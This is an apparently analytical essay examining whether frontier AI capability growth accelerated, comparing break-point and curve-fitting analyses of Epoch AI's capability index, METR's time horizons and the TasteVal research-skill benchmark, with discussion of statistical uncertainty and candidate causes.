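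The fit in the last row doesn't require the lines to meet. With at least three models on each side, the best place to divide the series is between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The SSR falls to 87, and BIC, which penalizes the extra coefficient, falls to 41.9, compared with 47.0 for joined lines. The second line starts about 14 points below the first, so on this fit progress stopped for roughly a year after GPT-4 and then resumed at close to its earlier rate. The 14.6 comes from only five models, so we can't put much trust in it, and the 8.3 is not much more reliable.

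Since April 2024 the frontier has risen by 15 or 16 points a year in every version. The pace before that could have been anywhere from 3 to 15 points a year.

### Were reasoning models responsible?

Reasoning models could have caused a kink that the fit dates to April, even though the public could not use one of these models until September. If scores jump and then climb faster, joined lines cannot reproduce the jump, so they tend to bend before it happens. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the line through the record-setting reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and stood at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, while the line through the non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year and stood at 132.6. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024, so a fit with joined lines could produce a kink in April even if nothing changed until September.

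Both accounts fit the December 2025 scores from GPT-4 onwards about equally well. Two lines that meet on 8 April give an SSR of 29, while two separate lines divided just before o1-mini give 26 but use one more coefficient.

Non-reasoning models provide the stronger evidence against a simple link. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, their best score rose from 126.2 to 126.5 in the year before Claude 3 Opus and to 137.6 in the year after. A line through the nine record-setting non-reasoning models of that second year rises by about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for reasoning models. The figure of 6 points a year is an average over both years.

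Non-reasoning models therefore began improving faster about half a year before o1-preview. One possible reason is that GPT-4 was an outlier at launch, as The Decoder says. OpenAI's rivals needed a year to catch up, and their progress did not move the frontier until then. Another is that laboratories were already improving their non-reasoning models through better data or more reinforcement learning. Some later non-reasoning models may also have learned from the output of reasoning models, but this can't explain the gains of spring 2024.

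Reasoning models still made a visible difference. On 12 September 2024 their line stood almost five points above the line for non-reasoning models, and reasoning models have set every overall record since. Their effect on the slope is harder to measure because Epoch AI's non-reasoning line ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the two lines overlap for less than six months.

### Eight curves on four metrics

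Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with a test of forecasts. It fitted eight curves to each metric:

- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one kink, if BIC favoured one
- five smooth curves that can accelerate, from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date

Adding the smooth curves was useful because the first analysis had compared the kink only with a straight line. A kinked line also fits a gradually accelerating trend better than a straight line does, so the search would produce a break date even if the change was gradual and had no single date.

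The metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI had already reported a 40% speed-up in the time horizons, which it dated to October 2024.

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error in predicting later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated this to the end of the series. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the six months after each cut-off. A flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, but it forecasts better only if its extra bends continue into the future. The method therefore does not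 need a complexity penalty like the one that makes BIC unreliable in short series.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best on three of the four metrics. The reasoning models' line was two to three times as steep, with a one-off jump between them. But when Epoch AI removed one observation at a time to test the ranking, several accelerating curves were close to the best on each metric. Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but that it could not determine the growth rate precisely. It describes the removal test as approximate, not as a formal statistical test.

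The winning model also had an advantage because Epoch AI specified which models were reasoning models, a label that analysts chose after seeing how well those models performed. For the kinked line, Epoch AI had to estimate the break from a few points. In the frontier version of the ECI, no non-reasoning model set an overall record after o1-mini, so dividing the models by type is the same as dividing them at 12 September 2024. The result is evidence for a break near that date rather than a straight line, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning caused the break.

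The three metrics are also not independent. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which are also part of the ECI. Epoch AI points out that all three metrics lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and laboratories have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

WeirdML was the exception, showing no sign of acceleration. A single straight line forecast its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories have not trained models for such restricted conditions. If so, the result fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration elsewhere, because progress did not speed up where that training was missing. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models,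 which may be too little to reveal a change of slope.

### How often the method raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested how well they could detect a change of pace with the index by simulating histories in which they knew the true pace of progress. In a typical simulation, 600 models appeared over ten years, each was scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the pace of progress doubled at a chosen date. They estimated the index from the simulated scores, fitted a kinked line to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the line's two slopes passed a threshold.

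With moderate noise, a doubling was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

When Ho and colleagues simulated histories with no acceleration, the method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the history. If the method detects every real doubling and a doubling had a 50% chance of happening, a detection would be right 72% of the time. If a doubling had only a 20% chance, a detection would be right 40% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

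They also ran the method on real data and found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from roughly 8 to 16 points a year on Epoch AI's scale. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2, so by their own rule they did not detect an acceleration. The agreement with Epoch AI's result adds little evidence, because both analyses draw on Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores.

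The real rate of false alarms could be higher than 38%. Ho and colleagues generated the artificial scores from the same S-curve that they then fitted. Their simulated benchmarks also became harder at a steady rate regardless of what the models could do, whereas real benchmark designers respond to the models they want to test.

### Could the scale have changed instead?

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), an essay by Gregory Lewis, objects to the index's assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, differing only in position and steepness. If the curves differ in shape, the scores can still rank models but cannot determine the distances between them. The same results would then be compatible with steady, accelerating or slowing progress.

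Lewis proposes how this could have created the 2024 break. Many new benchmarks appeared around that time, and most of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. As these benchmarks entered the index, its single capability score may have come to depend more on those skills, so the newest models would have gained points faster than their general ability improved.

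As evidence, Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. They are about twice as steep without the penalty that Ho and colleagues use to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. Lewis also notes that WeirdML, a single benchmark with a relatively shallow slope, showed no acceleration.

Steeper slopes would distort the index only if the shared S-curve were also wrong, because the calculation estimates each benchmark's slope and allows for it. Lewis acknowledges this, calls the case far from conclusive and offers a more ordinary explanation for the slopes. Most models in the data are recent, so scores on many older benchmarks are bunched near the ceiling, which can make those benchmarks' estimated slopes shallower.

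Epoch AI maintains that the scale is linear and that a change in its slope means faster or slower progress, but it accepts that other things we care about may not be linear in ECI points. Ho and colleagues' robustness checks partly address this concern. They removed benchmarks at random 100 times, and the median pace was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set. They also tried a straight line in place of the S-curve, and it fitted about equally well. These checks support the estimate of the average pace, but they do not test whether the pace changed in 2024.

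In a more relevant check, Ho and colleagues split benchmarks from 2024 onwards into those on which major laboratories publish results and those on which they don't. Models looked 0.12 units (about three ECI points) more capable on the first group, though the difference could be due to chance. In Epoch AI's fit, the faster pace had added about 11 points to the frontier by November 2025. Even if the three points were real and all arose after the break, they would account for only about a quarter of that gain. But the comparison leaves out older benchmarks, so it can't measure a shift from old tests to new ones.

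A more direct test would be to rebuild the index using only benchmarks that existed before 2024 and search it for a break. Lewis did not try this, on the grounds that removing so many scores could hide a real change. Not finding the break would therefore prove little, but finding it would be strong evidence that the newer benchmarks did not create it.

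## Did METR's time horizons speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI dated the ECI break to April 2024 and ran the same search on METR's time horizons. Progress sped up there too, by about 40%, but the best-fitting date was October 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview between those dates, so the release could explain a speedup that began in October but not one that began in April. Later results support the faster pace, but the data aren't enough to determine when it began.

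### From task results to a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits this curve to the results:

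chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the chance is 70% on a 15-minute task and 30% on a four-hour task.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes people predicts AI success well across many tasks. It is a weaker guide to any single task. GPT-5, for example, has a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

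The equation depends only on the ratio of t to h, so a rise from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as a rise from 5 to 10 hours. Both rises have the same height on a logarithmic chart. A break in the slope of the logarithm is a change in the doubling time.

### The October 2024 break

METR's first estimates put the doubling time at about seven months over the long run and about four months for models from 2024 onwards. The second figure depends heavily on the starting date. The record time horizon was 8.6 minutes in November 2023, 9.2 minutes in May 2024 (GPT-4o) and 39 minutes in December 2024 (o1). Starting from GPT-4o gives a doubling time of 104 days. Starting from the November 2023 record gives 185 days, because it includes six months with almost no progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) also uses 185 days for 2024, compared with about 210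 days historically and 135 days in 2025. By these figures, most of the speed-up came in 2025.

A least-squares search picks the start of any speedup from the data rather than by eye. The table shows the best-fitting joined lines for the time horizons that Epoch AI published with its analysis, and for the same estimates with METR's own release dates and list of record-setting models.

| Series | Records | Best kink | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | F-statistic |
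|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data | 15 | About 1 October 2024 | 200 days | 140 days | 10.4 |
| Epoch AI's data without Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | Mid-September 2024 | 199 days | 151 days | 5.9 |
| METR's dates and records | 17 | Mid-May 2024 | 225 days | 135 days | 20.5 |

The first row closely matches the break that Epoch AI reported. In the second row, dropping one model lowers the F-statistic below Andrews's 5% threshold of 8.68, though that threshold is again only a rough guide. Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the series, had a time horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to about 20 hours.

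In the third row, the break moves to the other side of o1-preview. Epoch AI dated GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to September 2023, after GPT-4, so it never held the record. METR dated it to March 2022, so it set a record with a low score. METR also dated GPT-2 nine months earlier than Epoch AI did and included the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which lies well below the trend.

Neither series dates the kink precisely. With the likelihood-ratio cut-off of 2.7 used for the ECI, Epoch AI's data allow a kink anywhere from late April 2024 to mid-March 2025. METR's dates allow one from December 2023 to mid-October 2024. Both ranges include the release of o1-preview.

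### What the revised tasks changed

In January 2026 METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a set of 228, called version 1.1. It also changed its testing software, which had only a small effect.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

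The estimate of the recent pace rose because the estimated time horizons of older models fell while those of newer models rose. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the original estimate's interval of 129 to 211 days.

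METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 for version 1.1, so its long-run trend combines their old estimates with new ones for later models. This could exaggerate a break in the trend. The original estimates imply a doubling time of 210 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and 172 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, a slope ratio of 1.2. With the new estimates from GPT-4 onwards, the doubling times are 231 and 151 days, a ratio of 1.5. If the new tasks would also have lowered the three oldest estimates, the early doubling time would have lengthened less and part of the increase in the ratio would disappear.

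Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for the small number of people who tried each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The check could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the times for those tasks too short compared with the times for easy ones and affect the estimated doubling time.

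The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

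The frontier was in that easy range from March 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was about 5 minutes, until October 2024, when an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes. Steadily improving models would have appeared to slow down after leaving the range, but the measured pace increased. Fithian's result therefore makes a real speed-up in late 2024 more likely. It also means that doubling times counted from the start of 2024 include months when the frontier was still in the easy range.

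*How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic objection, that METR's method produces the straight line. It argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task almost inevitably continues the trend. This would explain why the points look so regular. It would not by itself explain why the line became steeper, unless one more success moved the estimate further at longer task lengths, which can happen when the task set contains few long tasks.

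### Explanations for the faster trend

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly, came too early to explain a break in either series. OpenAI released InstructGPT, which it trained this way, in January 2022, almost two years before the earliest plausible break.

Chain-of-thought reasoning is a better explanation, but how well it fits depends on the disputed date. If the trend changed in May 2024, the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out four months too late to have caused it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had already reached a time horizon of 19 minutes in June, twice GPT-4o's. If the trend changed in October, o1-preview came out about three weeks before the change.

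The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, set the next record after o1-preview. It reached a time horizon of 30 minutes in October, compared with 22 for o1-preview. Their confidence intervals overlap widely, so the order could be wrong, but a model without long chains of thought at least roughly matched o1-preview.

Laboratories may have used reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they used it to produce long chains of thought. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so this would explain both the strength of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later success of reasoning models. Training on more and better examples of software engineering would have a similar effect. Laboratories have not published enough about their 2024 training to distinguish between these explanations or to show when either change in training happened.

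Epoch AI's forecasting test linked the faster trend to reasoning models but did not separate the effect of reasoning from that of other changes that came with those models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines AI-assisted research. Such research probably did not cause a break in 2024, because the best models then failed half of the tasks that took people 40 minutes.

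If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the pace should eventually fall back unless something else sustains it. Laboratories could speed up progress for a while by raising the share of computing power spent on this training, but that share cannot grow indefinitely.

### Two S-curves instead of a break

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose a model that leads to a plateau. They treat a model's time horizon as the product of its base capability and a boost from reasoning:

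h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here d is the release date, and b and r are S-shaped logistic curves, each with its own timing and steepness. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of the two contributions. For non-reasoning models, r is zero.

On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve rises in a nearly straight line at first. Its slope has halved by the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, and then falls towards zero. Multiplying S-curves adds their logarithms, so a second technology can keep the product rising as the first levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that, for any number of technologies with evenly spaced inflection points, the product grows exponentially until the first inflection, more slowly until the last, and then reaches a plateau.

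They fitted the model to 15 record-setters, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fit put the inflection at 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast follows METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. They also fitted a single S-curve, with its inflection at 6 June 2025. The table gives each curve's root mean squared error.

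| Curve | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 |
| Two S-curves | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 18 |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | 23 |
| Two exponentials | 54 |

Measuring errors in minutes favours curves that fit the latest models. A curve that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by 10% is off by 16 minutes, while one that predicts double GPT-4's is off by only 5. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, where doubling GPT-4's would be by far the larger error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason. They also point out that their model has more parameters and that they tested it only on the data used to fit it. METR objects to S-curves because their early part looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

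The single S-curve implied a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, since the records on either side of its inflection were 91 minutes (o3) and 110 minutes (Grok 4). Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, exceeded that ceiling at 289 minutes.

The two-curve forecast lasted longer. METR's original trend reaches about five hours in July 2026. The forecast allows about 12 hours at most, because after that date the reasoning boost could grow by less than a factor of two and base capability would already be near its ceiling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week.

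Evaluations of other models during 2026 did not show a plateau either. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

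Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if no new breakthrough as large as reasoning occurred, and they offered their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. The specific forecast was wrong, but the general idea is hard to refute because adding a third S-curve could always account for further growth. To test it, someone would have to name the new technology and date its start before fitting the curve.

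### Too few long tasks

The latest time horizons are also the least precise. Version 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The added tasks still lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Even after the improvement, METR's task set could not measure the next model precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures on the longest tasks, the results barely limit how long the fitted time horizon could be.

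The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, which is almost 11 months of progress even at a doubling time of 89 days. If the true value was 5.3 hours, the model made no progress over Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate in version 1.1 was 320 minutes (5.3 hours). If it was 66 hours, the record rose more than twelvefold in two and a half months. A break search that uses only the central estimate ignores this range, even though the point strongly influences the final slope because it is at the end of the series.

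When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the series in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The series could therefore no longer show whether the pace was changing again.

Cotra doubts that more long tasks would fully solve the problem. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but people can usually split a month-long software project into parts and work on them in parallel. An AI system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might then manage much larger projects by dividing them up, in which case human time would no longer be a good measure of difficulty.

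### The November 2026 update

METR extended its measurements in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) kept the time horizon and added diagnostics for it, as well as a modelling method called MCI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a set of much longer tasks and other tasks that depend on judgment.

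The reported results show no new change of slope. According to Faisal, the time horizon kept doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is almost exactly the doubling time that the original tasks gave for models from 2024 onwards, and somewhat slower than the 89 days from version 1.1. The difference from version 1.1 is not evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks have changed.

The faster pace has nevertheless lasted. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If horizons had doubled every 196 days from then on, as in the long-run trend, they would not have reached a 40-hour working week until June 2027. The best models reached that length at least seven months earlier, so the steeper slope does not depend on Claude Opus 4.5 alone. The slowdown expected from reinforcement learning's limited share of computing power had not appeared either.

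Results on judgment tasks suggest that the speed-up may not apply to all kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks have no comparable results from 2023 or 2024, so nobody can yet look for a break in progress on them.

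## The December 2025 break in TasteVal

METR's judgment tasks have no results for older models, but *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of a related skill, has results going back to GPT-4. It tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. One of two measures calculated from the same runs doubled every 14.0 months until 11 December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards. The other had no significant break.

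### Eight tasks and a fixed programmer

TasteVal has eight research tasks, covering work such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that laboratories cannot train on them. They published an example that they did not use, in which the researcher selects a tenth of a large pool of web text in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it predicts unseen text.

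The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. A run ends after it has used one H100, a processor for AI work, for 40 hours, or after 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who directed the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task is the expert baseline.

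TasteVal tested 20 models six times on each task and fitted trends to 17 of them, leaving out three that were not at the frontier at release. The series keeps models whether or not they set a record, including GPT-5.4, which scored below the older GPT-5.2. It therefore avoids the record filter's bias towards lucky scores. All the models used the same coding agent, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o needed a simpler interface.

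### Two measures from the same runs

The compute multiplier is the processor time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the processor time the model needs to reach it. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker one. The model o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert needed about 7% of o1's processor time to match its final score.

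The performance multiplier is based on final results, regardless of time. A deliberately weak solution counts as 0 and the expert's final score as 1, so a model whose final score is halfway between them gets 0.5.

| Model | Release | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Jun 2023 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
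| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37. Most of this uncertainty comes from large differences between tasks, which affect all the models similarly. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore trust the trend more than any one model's score.

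### The search and its result

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a sup-F test on the logarithm of each measure, fitting separate lines before and after the break with at least three models on each side. They calculated the p-value from 3,000 artificial series without a break, each made by adding reshuffled residuals to a single fitted line.

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date with the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
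| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months, then 3.0 | 14.6 months throughout |

Both searches peak at the release of GPT-5.2, but about 360 of the 3,000 artificial series had an F of 7.2 or more, so the break in the performance multiplier is not statistically significant. It would have been significant by Andrews's table, which is unreliable for so short a series. With two coefficients free to change, the multiplier's statistic is 14.4, well above the table's threshold of 11.72.

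The low p-value for the compute multiplier is evidence against one steady exponential trend with independent errors, but it does not show that the pace changed suddenly. The residuals from the single-line fit are positive at both ends of the series and negative in the middle, and a smoothly accelerating curve would leave the same pattern. Reshuffling the residuals also assumes that errors are independent from one model to the next.

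### How firm is December?

Claude Opus 4.5 came out 17 days before GPT-5.2 and belongs to the slow period. A line through the six models up to Opus 4.5 gives a compute multiplier of about 0.13 on 11 December, when GPT-5.2 came out, but GPT-5.2 scored 0.28. The estimated date of the break therefore depends heavily on how unusual GPT-5.2 was.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap that redraws the tasks and then the runs within each task. They searched for the break separately in each of the 1,000 draws, and only 48% of the draws put it on 11 December. Another 20% put it at the release of GPT-5.4, and the next most common dates were the releases of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, so the plausible dates span almost five months.

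Searching for the break date again in every draw also includes uncertainty about that date in the interval for the new pace. The 95% interval for the later doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, compared with 2.3 to 4.8 months if the break date is fixed at 11 December. The earlier doubling time is much less certain, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months. The intervals for the earlier and later doubling times do not overlap, so the evidence that the pace increased is stronger than the evidence for how much it increased or when.

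The estimate of the new pace also changed little when Jaffe and Sherburn varied the analysis. The median doubling time after the break was 2.7 months in their standard bootstrap and stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every variation. Joined lines gave the lowest median, 2.5 months, as we would expect if the separate lines contain a small upward jump, which joined lines turn into extra slope. Dropping the two newest models gave 3.0 months and weakened the evidence for a break most. Even then, 82% of draws had a significant break, compared with at least 91% in every other variation.

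### Why only one measure bends

The two measures show large gaps between different pairs of models. Between o1 and o3, the performance multiplier nearly doubled while the compute multiplier barely changed. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold and the performance multiplier only 13%.

Diminishing returns would explain this. Averaged over tasks, the expert needed only about 8% of the processor time to match o3, which achieved 43% of the expert's final gain, but 28% to match GPT-5.2, which achieved 70%. A small difference in results between strong models can therefore correspond to more processor time than a large difference between weak ones.

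Suppose an expert scores 0.25 after 5 hours and gains 0.25 each time the hours double, reaching 0.5 after 10 hours and 1 after 40. Models with final scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 then have compute multipliers of 0.125, 0.25 and 1. The performance multiplier doubles at each step, but the compute multiplier doubles and then quadruples. If performance doubled every 14.6 months, the doubling time of the compute multiplier would fall smoothly from 21 months at a score of 0.25 to about 5 months at a score of 1. So diminishing returns alone could produce much of the bend that Jaffe and Sherburn found, even if final results kept improving at the same rate.

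This does not make the performance multiplier the more accurate measure, because if each gain is harder to achieve than the last, models may need to get better at research faster and faster just to keep final results improving steadily. Jaffe and Sherburn prefer the compute multiplier because forecasters can use it directly. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling the processor time available for experiments.

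The results for shorter runs fit the same explanation. When Jaffe and Sherburn counted only the first part of each run, the later doubling time lengthened for the compute multiplier and shortened for the performance multiplier, from 14.6 months to 10.5 with a 5-hour limit. The two measures therefore disagree less when the runs stop before returns have diminished as far.

Growth in the performance multiplier may also have sped up by too little for the test to detect. A line through the six models before GPT-5.2 gives a doubling time of about 28 months. The rise from GPT-5.2's 0.70 to Claude Opus 5.5's 1.14 took just over nine months, a doubling time of about 13 months. With a p-value of 0.12, chance could plausibly explain this difference, but the result does not show that the pace stayed the same.

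### Could the reference models have created the break?

The compute multiplier works only for models reasonably close to the reference. If a model's final score is below the expert's first submission, the multiplier cannot measure how far below it is. If a model passes the expert's best score, the multiplier measures how quickly it reached that score but not how far it went beyond it. The performance multiplier does not have this upper limit, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best possible score is far above the expert's.

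To extend its range, TasteVal compared each model with one of three references: GPT-4, the human experts or Claude Opus 5. It then converted the results to a common scale using models that could be measured against two neighbouring references. For example, if a model has a multiplier of 0.6 against the experts and 0.3 against Opus 5, then Opus 5 is twice as efficient as the experts. An error in this ratio would raise or lower the results of every model on one side of the switch between references, much as a change of test procedure would.

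Each model's release date determines its reference, and the reference switches halfway between one reference's date and the next. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the human experts the date of Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026. With GPT-4 dated to June 2023, the switch from GPT-4 to the experts falls in early December 2024, a year before the break. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026 (Maier, *Both Columns, One Vendor*, 2026), so the switch from the experts to Claude Opus 5 falls in late June 2026, more than six months after the break.

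The experts are therefore the reference for every model from o1 to Claude Opus 4.8, so a change of reference cannot have caused the change of pace within that group. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 or 15 months from o1 to Opus 4.5, and about every three and a half months from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.8.

The June 2026 switch could still have distorted the later slope, because it affects the newest models. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by comparing every model directly with the experts, and the later doubling time again stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

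The lower limit of the range is harder to dismiss. Jaffe and Sherburn do not use a model to link two references if its multiplier against either is below 0.05, and o1 and o3 are only just above that level. On some tasks, these models' runs may have ended below the expert's first submission. Some of the progress from o1 to o3 would then go unmeasured, making the early trend look too flat and the break too large.

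### Explanations that a training change must compete with

A change in training could explain the break only if it helped both OpenAI and Anthropic at around the same time. The mix of companies did change, as five of the six models before the break came from OpenAI and six of the eleven from GPT-5.2 onwards came from Anthropic. But progress also sped up among OpenAI's models alone. Their compute multiplier doubled about once a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then rose thirteenfold within 15 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, a doubling time of four months or less.

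Faster general progress explains only part of the break. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the ECI instead of the release date, the trend still broke at GPT-5.2 (F = 14.5, p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. The slope became 4.7 times as steep against time and 3.4 times as steep against the ECI, so a faster rise in the ECI accounts for a factor of about 1.4. The rest could come from a training change that specifically improved experimental skill, or from diminishing returns in the expert's score.

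A model's result also depends on how much it thinks. Claude Opus 5 has a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, a difference equal to about three and a half months of progress at the new pace. Jaffe and Sherburn used the highest setting for nearly every reasoning model, but that setting may allow far more thinking in a 2026 model than in a 2025 one. The 40-hour limit does not count this thinking. Part of the speed-up could therefore come from models using more computing power on each decision.

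Reinforcement learning is a natural candidate for the cause because every task provides a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models depend on seeing that score by hiding it on four tasks. The compute multiplier fell by about half for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, but Opus 5 remained eight to ten times as efficient as Opus 4.5, so its advantage was not limited to experiments with visible scores. Reinforcement learning could still be the cause, since skills learned on scored tasks may carry over to others. Four tasks are also too few to measure precisely how much hiding the score matters.

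Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that laboratories may not yet train models directly for experimental skill, which could be improving as a by-product of general progress. AI-assisted research is another possible cause. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's estimate of a doubling in Anthropic's pace covers the period since October 2025, and METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. If that is right, many small improvements, rather than a single change in training, could have raised the compute multiplier.

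## Anthropic's capability index and the search for a cause

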